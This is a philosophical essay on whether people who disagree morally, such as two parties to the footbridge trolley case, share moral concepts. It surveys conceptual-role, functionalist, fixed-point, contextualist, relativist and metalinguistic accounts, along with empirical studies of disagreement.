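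The answers can combine in eight ways, but only some of these have well-known defenders. Boyd's theory of moral reference has wide roles along with narrow ones that are non-normative and purely doxastic. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith differ from Boyd mainly in including links to motivation. Wedgwood uses only narrow roles, which are normative and conative. Sinclair classifies Gibbard's narrow roles as non-normative and conative. This fits Gibbard's 2009 talk less well, because he says there that the claim that someone contradicts himself by believing an act unwarranted and deciding to do it is normative.

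Sinclair rejects the four purely doxastic accounts because they can't explain why moral judgements have a special connection with action. He also rejects the four accounts with wide roles, two of which are purely doxastic. His reason is the Moral Twin Earth thought experiment, in which links to different properties don't seem to stop people on the two planets from disagreeing about what is right. This leaves only the narrow, conative accounts.

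Sinclair infers that people on the two planets have the same concept of rightness because they disagree about what is right. He then attributes their disagreement to their opposed attitudes to the same act, and perhaps a motive to change each other's attitudes. But if opposed attitudes are enough for disagreement, the two peoples could disagree even if their words had different contents. Ana wants the stranger pushed and Ben wants him left alone, whatever either of them means by "forbidden". So Sinclair's explanation of the disagreement undermines part of his case against wide roles.

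### Does the role pick out a property?

Sinclair mainly argues against Wedgwood's claim that *ought* refers to a robust property, meaning one that is a genuine part of the world. He doesn't object to the weaker sense in which any predicate refers to something, so that "forbidden" is true of exactly the acts that are forbidden. But he denies that a rule that only connects states of mind with one another could pick out anything more substantial.

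Sinclair follows Laura and François Schroeter, who observe that a person could follow Wedgwood's rule perfectly without being sensitive to any property of acts. Someone could decide which act is better by tossing a coin, and then always form the matching intention. She would be following the rule, but it would be odd to say that she was keeping track of a moral property. Sinclair thinks the rule's resemblance to the rules for "and" and "not" doesn't help, because these logical words don't refer to robust properties either.

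Wedgwood could reply that there are independent reasons to think that moral concepts refer to robust properties, and that the rule only has to determine which ones. Sinclair answers with a dilemma. If the rule alone determines the referent, nothing justifies taking the referent to be a property in the world. If something else helps to determine it, two concepts could have exactly the same rule even though only one referred to a robust property. But a theory of a concept is supposed to explain what it takes to have it, so two concepts that take the same abilities to grasp should not differ in whether they refer to a robust property.

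The second half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks. On Wedgwood's view, every concept refers to whatever makes its rules valid and complete. So if a robust property makes certain intentions correct, every concept with his rule refers to that property, and otherwise none does. Whether such a property exists depends on the world. Similarly, people could understand "phlogiston" before they knew whether there was any.

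Sinclair's argument about the coin-tosser is stronger. Wedgwood could say that she lacks the concept, because someone who thinks one act is better than another must be responding to some feature of the acts. He would then need to add to his rule, and it is hard to see how he could do so without favouring either Ana or Ben. He could also say that she has the concept but applies it very badly. Either way, his account gives us a robust property only if it is already a robust fact that some intentions are correct. If "it is correct to prefer pushing" just means that pushing is better, the account gives us only the weaker kind of reference. So Sinclair is right that the role doesn't itself supply a robust property, but he has not shown that it rules one out.

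Ana and Ben can share the concept whether Sinclair or Wedgwood is right. For Sinclair, as for Gibbard, their disagreement is ultimately a conflict between attitudes. For Wedgwood, there is also a property that at least one of them is wrong about.

### Someone who doesn't care

The connection with decision can seem too strong. Suppose Ben's brother Carl agrees that pushing the stranger is forbidden. He can explain why, and he correctly predicts what Ben will say about new cases. But he would push the stranger for ten pounds, without reluctance or guilt. Philosophers call someone like Carl an amoralist. If making a moral judgement requires being motivated by it, Carl doesn't really think that pushing is forbidden. He only thinks that other people call it forbidden, much as Eklund's Martians record which acts are "thgir". Yet he seems to understand the word as well as Ben does.

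The usual reply is that the connection with motivation is defeasible, meaning that it can fail and still be part of the concept. Sinclair says that having a concept involves a general disposition to follow its rules, and a disposition can be present even when something stops it from operating. If Ben were severely depressed, he might think that he was forbidden to break a promise and not care about breaking it. He would still have the concept, and the thought would move him again when he recovered, or perhaps even on a better day.

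Gibbard has weakened his own view in a similar way. He used to hold that anyone who fully believed she ought to do something would do it, so people who seemed to act against their judgement had really changed their minds at the last moment. He now says that thinking an act warranted involves a strong tendency to do it, and that someone who decides on an act she thinks unwarranted is in a contradictory state of mind. Such states are possible, just as people can believe the premises of a valid argument and disbelieve its conclusion. Wedgwood's rule concerns what a judgement rationally commits someone to, so he can say much the same about Carl, but he still has to say that Carl has some disposition to follow the rule.

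These replies work well for Ben's depression but less well for Carl, if he has never cared about what is forbidden and nothing is stopping him from caring. One could say that Carl borrows the concept from people who do care. He learned "forbidden" from Ben, who uses it to make decisions and to blame people, and he can take part in Ben's arguments without sharing Ben's concern. This would explain why one amoralist is easier to imagine than an island of them. If nobody on Hare's island had ever been moved by thinking that someone was good, the missionary would have had no reason to translate the islanders' word as "good".

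Merli considers another answer, which combines a naturalistic account of morality with an expressivist account of what he calls the last "ought" before action. On this view, Carl can have the moral concept *forbidden* without being moved by it, though he must still be moved by his final conclusion about what to do. His reasons are that people who decide by thinking about beauty or their own interest may have moral failings, but it isn't clear that they are incoherent, and that even someone who always does what is right has to settle whether it always makes sense to do so. Eklund reports that Tristram McPherson holds a similar view, on which moral concepts lack full authority because only concepts whose function is to settle deliberation have such authority.

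This fits Carl better than the claim that he doesn't understand the word. But then "forbidden" is connected to decision less directly than *ought* is, and more of its meaning has to come from blame. Carl can meet that condition if he thinks that blame for pushing would be fitting, even though he doesn't feel guilty or blame anyone. Eklund also notes that the role that makes a concept normative need not involve motivation. If so, Carl is a problem only for some versions of the view that Ana and Ben share a concept by using it the same way.

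### When two concepts have one role

Suppose that "ought" plays the same role for Ana and Ben, but its referent also depends on something else, so the word refers to different properties when each of them uses it. Ana's word refers to producing the most welfare. Ben's word, which we can write "ought*", refers to complying with his principles. When Ana says that one ought to push and Ben says that one ought* not to, both are right.

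Now suppose someone understands both words, knows all this, and wonders which of them should guide her. Eklund points out that even asking the question is hard. If she asks which concept she ought to use, the answer may be *ought*, but if she asks which she ought\* to use, it may be *ought\**. It seems arbitrary to stick with *ought* merely because she learned it first. She is in the position of the well-informed visitor to Moral Twin Earth, and as *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* points out, a theory of what the words mean in English wouldn't solve her problem.

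Eklund raises this as a problem for what he calls ardent realism, the view that reality itself favours certain ways of acting. Ardent realists need more than objective truths about what people ought to do. There may also be objective truths about what people ought* to do, and reality would have to favour one set over the other. Some philosophers might answer that the right concept is the one that refers to the more elite property, which would mark a deeper division in the world or explain more. Eklund replies that a normative concept could refer to an elite property for reasons that have nothing to do with how well the concept guides action. Even if welfare explained more about the world than Ben's principles did, it wouldn't follow that Ana's word was the right one for guiding action.

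This form of the problem disappears if the role alone determines the referent. Eklund discusses J. R. G. Williams's version of this condition for *wrong*: necessarily, any concept that plays a certain role refers to one particular property. If the same holds for *ought*, then *ought* and *ought\** can't have the same role and refer to different properties, so at least one of Ana and Ben is mistaken about what to do. Wedgwood's account would meet the condition, as long as the same intentions are correct whoever is thinking about them. The problem takes a different form on Gibbard's account, where both words express plans. Someone who thinks that she ought to push and ought\* not to is planning to do two incompatible things. She has to change one of the plans, but she doesn't have to find out which of two properties is objectively the right one to act on.

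Eklund warns that the problem can return even if roles determine referents, because a slight difference in role might make a large difference to what a concept refers to. A community might connect its word for "forbidden" with shame and contempt instead of guilt and resentment. Its members would use the word to rule out acts much as Ana and Ben do, but it might refer to a different property, and someone who understood both words would again have to decide which to follow. According to Eklund, Billy Dunaway defends the weaker claim that two communities can use a basic term to have a real disagreement if they use it with the same normative role and differ at most in the moral theory they follow when applying it.

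This claim covers Ana and Ben only if "forbidden" has the same role for both of them, and it might not. If Ben distinguishes fitting blame from useful blame and Ana doesn't, the word has a slightly different role for her, and they could have the same problem on a single footbridge.

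## Sharing a concept by agreeing on cases and principles

Suppose a man believes that it is his duty to clasp his hands three times an hour. He praises people who do it, blames people who don't, and feels guilty when he forgets. He uses "duty" to decide what to do and whom to blame, just as Ana and Ben do, so if this use is all there is to the concept, he has it. Foot discussed a man like him in "Moral Beliefs" (1959). She thought that he wasn't making a moral judgement unless he could explain how the clasping was connected with human good or harm.

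The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) presents her argument as based on a comparison with pride. Nobody can be proud of just anything. A gardener may be proud because she thinks her pumpkin has won a prize, but she can't intelligibly stay proud of it once she learns that someone else's pumpkin won. Nor would it make sense to be proud of laying one hand on the other three times in an hour, unless something like a stroke had made this difficult. Foot concluded that a duty must also have a suitable object, and that having the right attitudes isn't enough.

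Hare answered that a man with such a duty would be odd but not conceptually confused. Foot's condition seems too narrow. If the man said that a god had commanded the clasping, and that it did nobody any good, most people would think he had a strange belief about his duties. But if he had no explanation, and couldn't see why anyone asked for one, they would suspect that he was playing a game or had a compulsion. So Foot is probably right that some background is necessary, though it may not have to concern human good or harm.

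Ana and Ben easily meet her condition. Ana can point to the five lives, and Ben can point to what a push would do to the stranger. But people with almost any moral view could meet it, so we need a more detailed account of what Ana and Ben share.

### Defining "forbidden" by its place in a theory

Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, propose that moral words get their meanings from their roles in folk morality, which is ordinary people's beliefs about right and wrong. They took the idea from a theory about the mind, according to which "pain" means, roughly, whatever state plays the role that people ordinarily associate with pain.

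They say folk morality has three kinds of clause. Input clauses connect nonmoral descriptions with moral ones, as in "killing is typically wrong". Internal role clauses connect moral descriptions with one another, like the inferences of deontic logic. Output clauses connect moral beliefs with behaviour. For example, people who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

A short list with one clause of each kind shows how the method works:

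1. It is forbidden to kill an innocent person, even to save other lives.
2. An act is required if and only if not doing it is forbidden.
3. People who believe that an act is forbidden tend not to do it.

We now replace "forbidden" with the variable x and "required" with y. The list becomes a single claim, called a Ramsey sentence: there are properties x and y such that killing an innocent person, even to save other lives, has x; an act has y if and only if not doing it has x; and people who believe that an act has x tend not to do it. If T(x, y) stands for these three conditions, we can define "forbidden" as follows:

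a is forbidden ↔ ∃x∃y (a has x & T(x, y))

In words, an act is forbidden if it has the property that fills the "forbidden" place in the theory. The right-hand side contains no moral words.

Ben accepts all three clauses. Ana accepts the second and third but rejects the first, because she thinks pushing the stranger is required. If the first clause belongs to the meaning of "forbidden", Ben wins the argument by definition. If we drop it, the other two clauses are too weak, because x could then be the property of being dangerous to the person who acts. People tend not to do what they believe is dangerous.

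We could instead replace the first clause with one that both accept, such as "it is forbidden to torture a stranger for amusement". This excludes danger, because a torturer may be safe. But it doesn't exclude producing less welfare than some alternative, which is the property Ana's theory picks out, or using a person as a mere means, which matters to Ben. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, raises this problem for the full theory. The method assumes that only one set of properties satisfies folk morality. If folk morality is weak enough to guarantee that some set satisfies it, it may be so weak that several do.

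The third clause raises another difficulty. Robinson, in *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan*, points out that Jackson's output clauses mostly concern judgements about what is right, not rightness itself. Someone who judges that a man is dangerous will treat him with caution whether or not he is, so it is unclear how the effects of moral judgements help to identify moral properties. Suppose x is the property of producing less welfare than some alternative. Ben believes that refusing to push has this property, but he refuses anyway. Ana believes that pushing uses a person as a mere means, but she would push. Neither property, thought of under that description, has the required effect on both of them.

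Jackson and Pettit have a much longer list in mind, and their main evidence for it is how people argue about utilitarianism. Critics object that utilitarianism would sometimes allow us to punish the innocent, which concerns an input clause. They object that people are sometimes permitted to do less than the best, which concerns an internal role clause. They also object that nobody could live up to a theory that gives no special weight to one's own concerns, which concerns an output clause. Jackson and Pettit say that if utilitarians could answer every objection of these three kinds, nothing would be left to argue about. They think this is because the clauses give the moral words their meaning.

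This is a good description of the argument Ana and Ben would have. Ana can't dismiss the belief that killing the innocent is forbidden without explaining why it seems true. But it doesn't show that the clauses determine what "forbidden" means. Astronomers also test theories against a large body of accepted observations, but few people would say that all those observations are part of the meaning of "planet".

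### Which commonplaces are central

Robinson's main objection is that people may differ about which parts of folk morality are central. Philosophers often try to separate the core of a concept from beliefs at its edges, so that they can attribute disagreements to mistakes about the edges. But some people treat their opinions on disputed cases as central. They refuse to give them up for a general principle, and act on them even when that is hard. Ben may be surer that pushing the stranger is prohibited than he is of any theory, while Ana may be surer that only welfare counts. The method then yields one concept of prohibition for Ana and another for Ben. Both may be legitimate, because neither has made a mistake about the facts or about how people use the word.

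An ordinary relativist would conclude that Ana and Ben don't disagree. They would be like two hotel guests who argue about whether their room has a sofa when only one of them counts a divan as a sofa. Robinson thinks some moral disputes are different, and calls his view ethical quasi-relativism. He imagines one person who says assisted voluntary euthanasia is always wrong, because his concept of what is right treats human life as sacrosanct. Another says it is often right, because her concept concerns well-being and suffering, within limits set by values such as autonomy. Their claims are logically consistent because they are applying different concepts, but they still have a kind of disagreement.

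To explain it, Robinson borrows the philosopher Michael Dummett's distinction between the conditions for applying a concept and the consequences of applying it. Someone who could recognise every winning position in chess but didn't know that players try to win would lack the concept of a win. Moral concepts also have consequences for what people feel and do. In Robinson's view, the two people in the euthanasia dispute have concepts that differ in their conditions but compete for the same consequences. Similarly, Ana and Ben each want their own standard to settle whom to stop and whom to blame.

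In his 1998 book *From Metaphysics to Ethics*, Jackson answered the problem of competing lists by defining moral words in terms of "mature folk morality", the theory people will reach through debate and critical reflection, or would reach if they kept at it. Ana and Ben could then share a concept now, despite their different lists, because they would end up with the same list.

Jackson and Pettit have a good reason to want this result. They say that people who disagree about which substances are poisonous must still agree on what it takes to be poisonous. Ana and Ben agree on what it takes for an act to be forbidden only if they can agree that it takes whatever property fills the role in mature folk morality. Jackson and Pettit offer as evidence of convergence that philosophers go on writing books about ethics, presumably because they think they might convince someone. This shows that philosophers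 hope for agreement, but it is weak evidence that they would reach it. Jackson and Pettit accept that the hope may be vain. There might instead be several mature theories that are similar in many ways. People who held different ones could really disagree about many questions, but on others they would disagree only in words.

Robinson thinks this fallback causes problems for today's moral arguments. Suppose each of us already belongs to the group whose mature theory we would accept. If Ana and Ben belong to different groups, they are talking past each other, and since nobody knows what the groups are, nobody can tell which arguments are real disagreements. Suppose instead that people don't yet belong to any group. Then either their present judgements determine what they mean, and the mature theory is irrelevant, or their words are vague on exactly the questions they dispute most.

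Even a single mature theory might not capture what Ana means today. She may expect reflection to correct some of her moral beliefs and still be committed to each of them, just as an author may stand by every claim in a book while writing in the preface that some are surely false. Ana and Ben might also disagree about what counts as reflecting well. If Ana says that a rational person discounts her horror at the push, and Ben says that a rational person gives it weight, they must settle part of their moral dispute before they can say where reflection would lead.

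### Claims that nobody could competently deny

If folk morality as a whole is too disputed to define a shared concept, a small part of it may do better. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2014), in *The moral fixed points*, list ten claims that they think any moral system must include if it is to apply to beings like us in a world like ours. Among them are the following:

- Torturing people merely because they have caused you some inconvenience is pro tanto wrong.
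- So is humiliating someone only for the pleasure of it.
- There is some moral reason to help people in distress when helping is very easy and costs very little.
- If acting justly is costless then, other things being equal, one should act justly.

"Pro tanto" means that something counts morally against the act, though something weightier might justify it. The restriction to beings like us allows for strange possibilities, such as a world where people regenerate soon after being killed. These fixed points are supposed to be the same for everyone, whereas Schroeder's could differ from one pair of speakers to the next.

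Cuneo and Shafer-Landau are nonnaturalists, who think that some moral truths are neither identical with natural facts nor true because of natural facts alone. They say that the fixed points are true because of the nature of the concepts involved, in something like the way it is true that bachelors are unmarried. According to Kyriacou's *From Moral Fixed Points to Epistemic Fixed Points*, what it is to torture children for fun guarantees that the concept *wrong* applies to it. On this view, someone who rejects one fixed point is, to that extent, an incompetent moral thinker, and someone who rejects many isn't thinking about morality at all.

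The hand-clasper could accept all ten and also believe he has a duty to clasp his hands. By this test he would be thinking about morality but have one bizarre opinion, which seems right. Perhaps Foot's example is persuasive because we imagine a man who thinks clasping his hands is his only duty.

Ana does less well, because the last claim on the list above looks false to her. She judges acts only by total welfare, so if a just and an unjust division of a prize would produce the same welfare, she will call the just one optional. Yet this hardly seems to make her incompetent with moral concepts. She knows what Ben means when he says that the just division is required, can predict which divisions he will object to, and has a reason for disagreeing with him.

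Cuneo and Shafer-Landau admit that their list may contain mistakes, so they could remove this claim. But if they removed every claim that a thoughtful person denied, they might have none left. Swinburne (2024) is more lenient in *How to Define ‘Moral Realism’*, requiring only that a system of moral principles include almost all of certain fixed points. Ana could then reject one or two and still be talking about morality.

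Error theorists are a harder test, because they deny that any act is right or wrong. Evers and Streumer (2016), in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, object that Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's view wrongly implies that error theorists are conceptually deficient. Ingram, in *The Moral Fixed Points*, is also sceptical of the proposal, although he is sympathetic to nonnaturalism. The best-known error theorist, J. L. Mackie, devoted the second half of his main book on ethics to moral questions, and it would be strange to say that he didn't understand them.

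An error theorist can still accept that *if* anything is wrong, torturing people because they have inconvenienced you is wrong, just as people who don't believe in witches can agree that a witch would have magical powers. This weaker, conditional claim about torture is a better candidate for a conceptual truth. Ana, Ben and Mackie could all accept it, so it could be part of a concept they share, but it wouldn't show that anything is wrong.

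Laskowski and Finlay have a different worry. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau hold that an act is wrong *if* it meets one of certain descriptions, but not *only if* it does, because they don't think *wrong* can be defined in nonmoral terms. But "wrong" might just mean the full list of those descriptions ("torture for convenience, or humiliation for pleasure, or …"), which would be a very long definition of the kind they reject. To avoid this, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau have to say that *wrong* also contains a further normative element. They would then need to explain how we know truths about that element which don't follow from the concept alone.

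None of the ten claims settles whether Ana may push the stranger in the footbridge case, so when she and Ben argue about the push, they must have something more in mind than the list. This could be the concept's role in decision and blame. The fixed points would then limit what can count as a morality, but Ana and Ben would share the concept partly because they use it in the same way.

### Sharing without matching beliefs

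Laura and François Schroeter hold that a continuing common practice makes a concept shared, because the people who take part in it treat one another as thinking about the same thing. They don't have to accept any particular list of claims. As a child, Ana may have believed that lying was always forbidden. When she gave up that belief, she continued her earlier line of thought without first comparing her old and new commonplaces to make sure that she was still on the same subject. She and Ben are connected in a similar way. They learned "forbidden" from people who had learned it from others, and each takes the other's remarks to be about a question they both face.

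This explains why Ana can reject almost any moral commonplace and still be arguing with Ben. It may also mean that the hand-clasper has the concept of duty, if he learned the word from his neighbours and is trying to talk about what they talk about.

Jackson and Pettit say that intending to mean what others mean neither guarantees that you will nor is necessary for doing so. They imagine a mathematician who wrongly thinks that other mathematicians count one as a prime number. He decides to exclude it, and so means what they mean by "prime" while intending not to. They also point out that English and Croatian speakers can disagree about moral questions, although few of them have intended "morally good" and "moralno dobro" to mean the same.

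The Schroeters could answer that bilingual speakers and translators connect the two languages in one wider practice. But this answer doesn't work for peoples who have never had contact, such as those of Earth and Moral Twin Earth. The first visitor would have to decide which foreign word to translate as "forbidden" before there was a common practice to rely on, and would presumably decide by looking at how people used their words in clear cases, in decisions and in blame.

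In *Thinking about Morality*, Sawyer argues instead that people share concepts because they acquire them in a shared world that anchors their thoughts. A child, an ancient Greek astronomer and a modern astronomer have very different beliefs about stars, but they all have the concept *star*. Some of them grasp it better than others. Sawyer thinks the same is true of moral concepts. Children first learn them from fairly clear examples, when adults tell them they have been kind, selfish or unfair. On Sawyer's view, the concepts refer to objective moral properties whatever the children later come to believe.

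On this view, Ana and Ben share the concept *forbidden* even if one of them grasps it badly. Since Sawyer also thinks that moral beliefs are essentially motivating, she could say that Carl, who doesn't care about what is forbidden, doesn't fully grasp the concept. It seems more accurate to say that such people grasp the concept to some degree than to say that they either have it or lack it.

But the comparison with stars assumes that there is a moral property to anchor moral words. Robinson accepts that water anchors the word "water", and that the official rules of Australian football anchor its name, so someone with a mistaken idea of either can still refer to it. He doubts that anything anchors "right" as firmly. When people disagree about a liquid, they can put some of it in a test tube, but Ana and Ben can't settle what they are talking about by pointing at the push.

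Sawyer infers that people with opposed moral views have the same concept from the fact that they disagree. She says that a campaigner for equal rights and an opponent of women's suffrage count as disagreeing about equality only because they both have the concept of equality. But if Robinson is right about the euthanasia dispute, people can disagree in a way that matters to them both without having the same concept, so the campaigner and her opponent might be doing that.

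## Disagreeing without sharing a concept

Hare, Horgan and Timmons, Sinclair and Sawyer all argue that people who disagree about morality must mean the same thing by their moral words. If people can disagree about morality without meaning the same thing, the case for a shared concept loses much of its support. There is also some evidence against a shared concept. We usually work out what someone means by a word partly from what she applies it to, and Ana and Ben apply "required" to different acts even when they agree about all the non-moral facts. With most words, that would be a reason to think they mean different things.

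Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, reject the inference. In one of their examples, someone says "There is one proton in the nucleus of a helium atom" and someone else replies "No, there are two." On a common theory of number words, "one" literally means "at least one", so both statements are true. The speakers still disagree, because the first believes and conveys that there is exactly one proton. They mean the same things by their words, but the example shows that a real disagreement need not be about what people literally say.

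### Required by some standard

Contextualists think that "pushing is required" is incomplete in the same way as "Feynman is tall". A man is tall relative to some standard of height, and an act is required relative to some moral standard, such as the rankings in Kratzer's theory. *Disagreement Lost and Found* (Finlay 2017) illustrates the view with two speakers much like Ben and Ana. When Immanuel says that one ought to tell the truth even to axe-wielding maniacs, he means that doing so is necessary for acting on a principle that everyone could follow. If Jeremy said the same sentence, he would mean that it is necessary for maximising happiness.

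Ana and Ben then seem to have nothing to disagree about, because Ana is saying that the welfare standard requires pushing, and Ben accepts that it does. Finlay answers that their attitudes to the push conflict. Ana cares about welfare, so when she says that pushing is required, she conveys that she favours it, and Ben conveys that he is against it. Gibbard makes a similar conflict part of what moral words mean, but for Finlay it comes from what people convey by using them.

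Why Ben can say "You're wrong" is harder to explain. If two friends are choosing a restaurant and one says "I like Mexican food", the other can't sensibly reply "That's false, I like Thai", even though their preferences conflict. Finlay's main explanation is that everyone knows "I" refers to the speaker, but most people don't notice that moral claims are relative to a standard. Ben therefore assumes he is denying what Ana said. The mistake is natural because many moral disputes are about a single claim. For example, two people who both judge acts by total welfare might argue about whether the stranger's body would stop the trolley. Such disputes are often hard to distinguish from disputes between people with different standards.

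Some people do hesitate to call either side wrong. Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe asked participants about speakers from very different cultures who made opposite claims about whether it was wrong to stab a random passer-by. Van Gorkum (2020) reports in *Meta-ethical Pluralism and Disagreement* that many participants said the speakers disagreed but that neither had to be mistaken. This fits contextualism well. But Ana and Ben learned their moral words in the same community, so people may be less willing to say that neither is mistaken.

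Relativists about truth explain "You're wrong" differently. They hold that the truth of a claim depends on the standard of the person assessing it, an approach John MacFarlane has developed for words such as "tasty". On this view, Ana and Ben are discussing the same claim, that pushing is required, which is true by Ana's standard and false by Ben's. Ben is right to say "You're wrong" because he is assessing her claim by his own standard, and Ana would be equally right to say it to him.

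On this view, Ana and Ben share a concept and understand their own words, which is an advantage over contextualism. But accepting and denying the same claim is not always enough for disagreement. Plunkett and Sundell mention two people in different possible worlds. One believes a claim that is true in her world, and the other disbelieves it because it is false in his. They aren't disagreeing, since each is right about a different world. A relativist has to explain why Ana and Ben aren't in the same position. The relativist could answer that Ana and Ben have to decide what happens to the same stranger, but this again explains their disagreement largely by a conflict over what to do.

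### Arguing about how to use a word

Perhaps Ana and Ben are really arguing about how people should use the word "required". Plunkett and Sundell call this kind of dispute a metalinguistic negotiation. Each speaker recommends a way of using a word by using it that way.

In a non-moral example, Oscar and Callie taste the chili they are cooking for a party. Oscar says that it is spicy, and Callie says that it isn't spicy at all. They agree about how it tastes, and there may be no settled fact about how hot chili has to be to count as spicy, so what each says may be true by their own threshold. But they will probably stop adding spice once they agree to call the chili "spicy", which gives them a good reason to argue about the threshold.

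"Spicy" is vague, but Plunkett and Sundell think people can have such disputes about other words too. Two people might know everything about the speed, strength and victories of the racehorse Secretariat and still argue about whether he was an athlete. One person's concept of an athlete may include animals while the other's doesn't.

In the footbridge case, Ana would be using "required" for acts that produce the most welfare, and Ben for acts that his principles demand, so both might be saying something true. But it still matters which concept the word expresses. People tend to do what they accept as required and to blame those who don't, so if Ana persuades everyone to use the word her way, someone may push the stranger.

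Finlay accepts that moral arguments often include disputes of this kind, but doubts that moral disagreement consists in them. Ana and Ben seem to be arguing about what to do with the stranger, not about what to call it. They could also disagree without ever talking to each other. Suppose Ana discusses the footbridge with her sister in one town while Ben discusses it with Carl in another. Neither needs to have an opinion about how people in the other conversation should talk. It is also hard to explain what Ana and Ben agree about when both say that torturing a stranger for amusement is forbidden, if they mean different things by "forbidden" and want everyone to adopt different standards. Finlay can say that they both oppose the torture.

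There is also a risk of regress. If Ana thinks people *should* use "required" her way and Ben thinks they shouldn't, we can ask whether they mean the same thing by "should". Plunkett and Sundell can stop the regress, because they count incompatible plans as a disagreement. But if Ana and Ben's plans for using a word can conflict without a shared "should", so can their plans for the stranger, and it seems unnecessary to explain their disagreement as one about language.

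In *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, Rast grants that some disputes about value are metalinguistic but thinks that Plunkett and Sundell get the order of justification backwards when they appeal to a word's existing social role. The footbridge case suggests why one might think so. Ana wants people to call the push "required" because she thinks that someone must save the five, and that belief doesn't rest on a view about how best to use the word.

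Klenk (2021), in *Moral realism, disagreement, and conceptual ethics*, uses the metalinguistic account to defend moral realism. If moral language evolved to help people cooperate, some deep moral disputes may really be about which use of moral words would best help them do so. Realists could then accept that the parties mean different things by moral words without explaining their disagreement as a clash of attitudes. Klenk claims only that this is true of some disputes, and the footbridge dispute doesn't seem to be one of them, because Ben would still call the push forbidden even if he were convinced that people would cooperate better if they called it required.

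### Two studies of clashing intentions

If conflicting plans can be enough for disagreement, Ana and Ben could disagree without sharing a moral concept. In *It's common sense*, Kürthy, Bex-Priestley and Shemmer (2023) ran two studies to find out whether ordinary English speakers would call such a conflict a disagreement. They preregistered both studies and recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk. After excluding people who failed questions about the story, they had 357 participants in the first study and 465 in the second.

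The story is about two friends, Buba and Kiki, whose community regards indecisiveness as a terrible vice. When two options seem equally good, people there pick one arbitrarily and form an intention to act on it, while still believing the options are equally good. Buba and Kiki have decided to spend the evening together, and think that going to a movie or a restaurant would be equally good. Buba arbitrarily picks the movie and Kiki the restaurant. Each then says that their pick is the only thing they are willing to do.

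In the first study, 203 participants said that Buba and Kiki had different intentions but still thought the options were equally good. Of these, 173 (85%) said that the friends disagreed about how to spend the evening. The second study added to the story that neither friend thought one option should be pursued over the other, in case participants had taken each friend to believe that they *should* do what he or she had picked. Of the 300 participants who then said that the friends had different intentions but the same views about what should be done, 245 (82%) still said that the friends disagreed.

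Participants who thought that the friends had changed their views were less likely to say that the friends disagreed, at 75% in the first study and 54% in the second. If people counted only conflicting beliefs as disagreement, these participants should have been more likely to say so.

These results are good evidence that English speakers don't reserve "disagree" for conflicting beliefs. But 40% of participants in the first study thought the friends had changed their views, although the story said otherwise, so some of them may not have understood it as the researchers intended. Kürthy and colleagues also can't rule out that participants attributed some other belief to the friends, such as a belief on Buba's part that Kiki should go along with his choice. Buba and Kiki are also planning an evening together, and it is harder to see a disagreement between people who make different plans independently.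 Ana and Ben are in a similar position to the friends as long as they are both standing on the footbridge, but not if they are arguing about what someone should have done on another footbridge a century ago.

The studies therefore weaken the inference from disagreement to a shared concept, but only when disagreement is the sole evidence. Ana and Ben also each think the other's judgement is mistaken. The researchers didn't ask whether Buba or Kiki was mistaken, and it would be odd for Buba to tell Kiki that her intention was false. A conflict of intentions explains why Ana and Ben disagree, but it doesn't fully explain why each thinks the other is mistaken.

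### Barring the disputed word

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a more direct test in his 2011 paper "Verbal Disputes". It checks whether people are arguing only about a word by barring them from using it. If they can't state any part of their disagreement without the word, the dispute was probably verbal.

Chalmers discusses an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them, and two people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. If we bar the phrase "go round", they can agree that he passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel but never from its front to its back, and they have nothing left to argue about.

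If we bar Ana and Ben from using "required" and "forbidden", they can still argue using "must" and "wrong". If we bar those too, they can argue about what Ana ought to do or whether she would deserve blame. But once we bar every normative word, they can say only that pushing would save more lives and would use the stranger as a means, and they agree about both. By the simple version of the test, then, their dispute is verbal.

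Chalmers allows for an exception when a concept is so basic that we have no simpler words for stating a disagreement about it, and he suggests that a basic "ought" may be such a concept. If it is, Ana and Ben fall silent because they have run out of words, though they still disagree. This seems to describe them better than it describes the people arguing about the squirrel, who would lose interest once they saw what had happened. Ana and Ben would still care very much whether anyone pushed the stranger. But an expressivist could say that only their conflicting attitudes remain, so the test doesn't show that they share the concept of a basic "ought".

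Barring a word is more useful when the word isn't basic. Ana and Ben also disagree about whether the stranger is required to jump. If they can't use "required" but can still use "best" and "blame", they may find that both think jumping would be best and that neither would blame him for staying where he is. Much of that dispute would then have been about the word. They would still disagree about the push, since Ben doesn't think that pushing would be best.

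### More than one moral concept

Contextualists can say that Ana and Ben follow the same rule for using "required" but apply it with different standards. Schroeder's Dividers, who doubt that all moral talk has a common subject, could go further. They could say, as meta-ethical pluralists such as Michael Gill and Ragnar Francén Olinder do, that people may not even share the rule. One person may use "wrong" for what is wrong whatever anyone thinks, while another uses it for what violates the norms of her society. Van Gorkum explains that these meanings could still be related, like the meanings of "healthy" when we apply it to a food and to an animal.

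Pluralists point out that philosophers have long argued about what moral words mean without agreeing, as we would expect if each theory were true of only part of moral talk. There is also evidence that ordinary people differ about whether moral questions have one right answer, and that they are less inclined to think so when an issue is controversial. Van Gorkum admits that this is not decisive, since philosophers have failed to settle many other questions about concepts. It also doesn't show that Ana and Ben have different concepts. They disagree about which acts are forbidden, but they may both think that whether an act is forbidden doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it.

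Van Gorkum thinks that even if people have different moral concepts, they can still disagree in roughly the way Finlay describes, by using those concepts to convey opposing attitudes. The main objection is that this makes moral talk much less direct than it seems. When Ben says that pushing isn't required, Ana takes him to be denying what she said, and the simplest explanation is that he is. It is also unclear why people would use several moral concepts if they mostly want to do the same thing with them. Van Gorkum suggests that some concepts may be better for conveying a preference and others the grounds for it, but he admits that this is speculative.

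People often convey more than they say, so a theory isn't false just because it is indirect. But they can usually separate what they say from what they convey. In the helium example, the person who objects could say "What you said is literally true, but there are two protons." Ben would not say to Ana "What you said is true, but don't push him", even after hours of argument have made her standard clear. A contextualist can reply that Ben knows her standard but doesn't realise that her claim is only about what it requires. That may be so, but then thoughtful people can remain mistaken about what they are saying even when they know each other's views very well.

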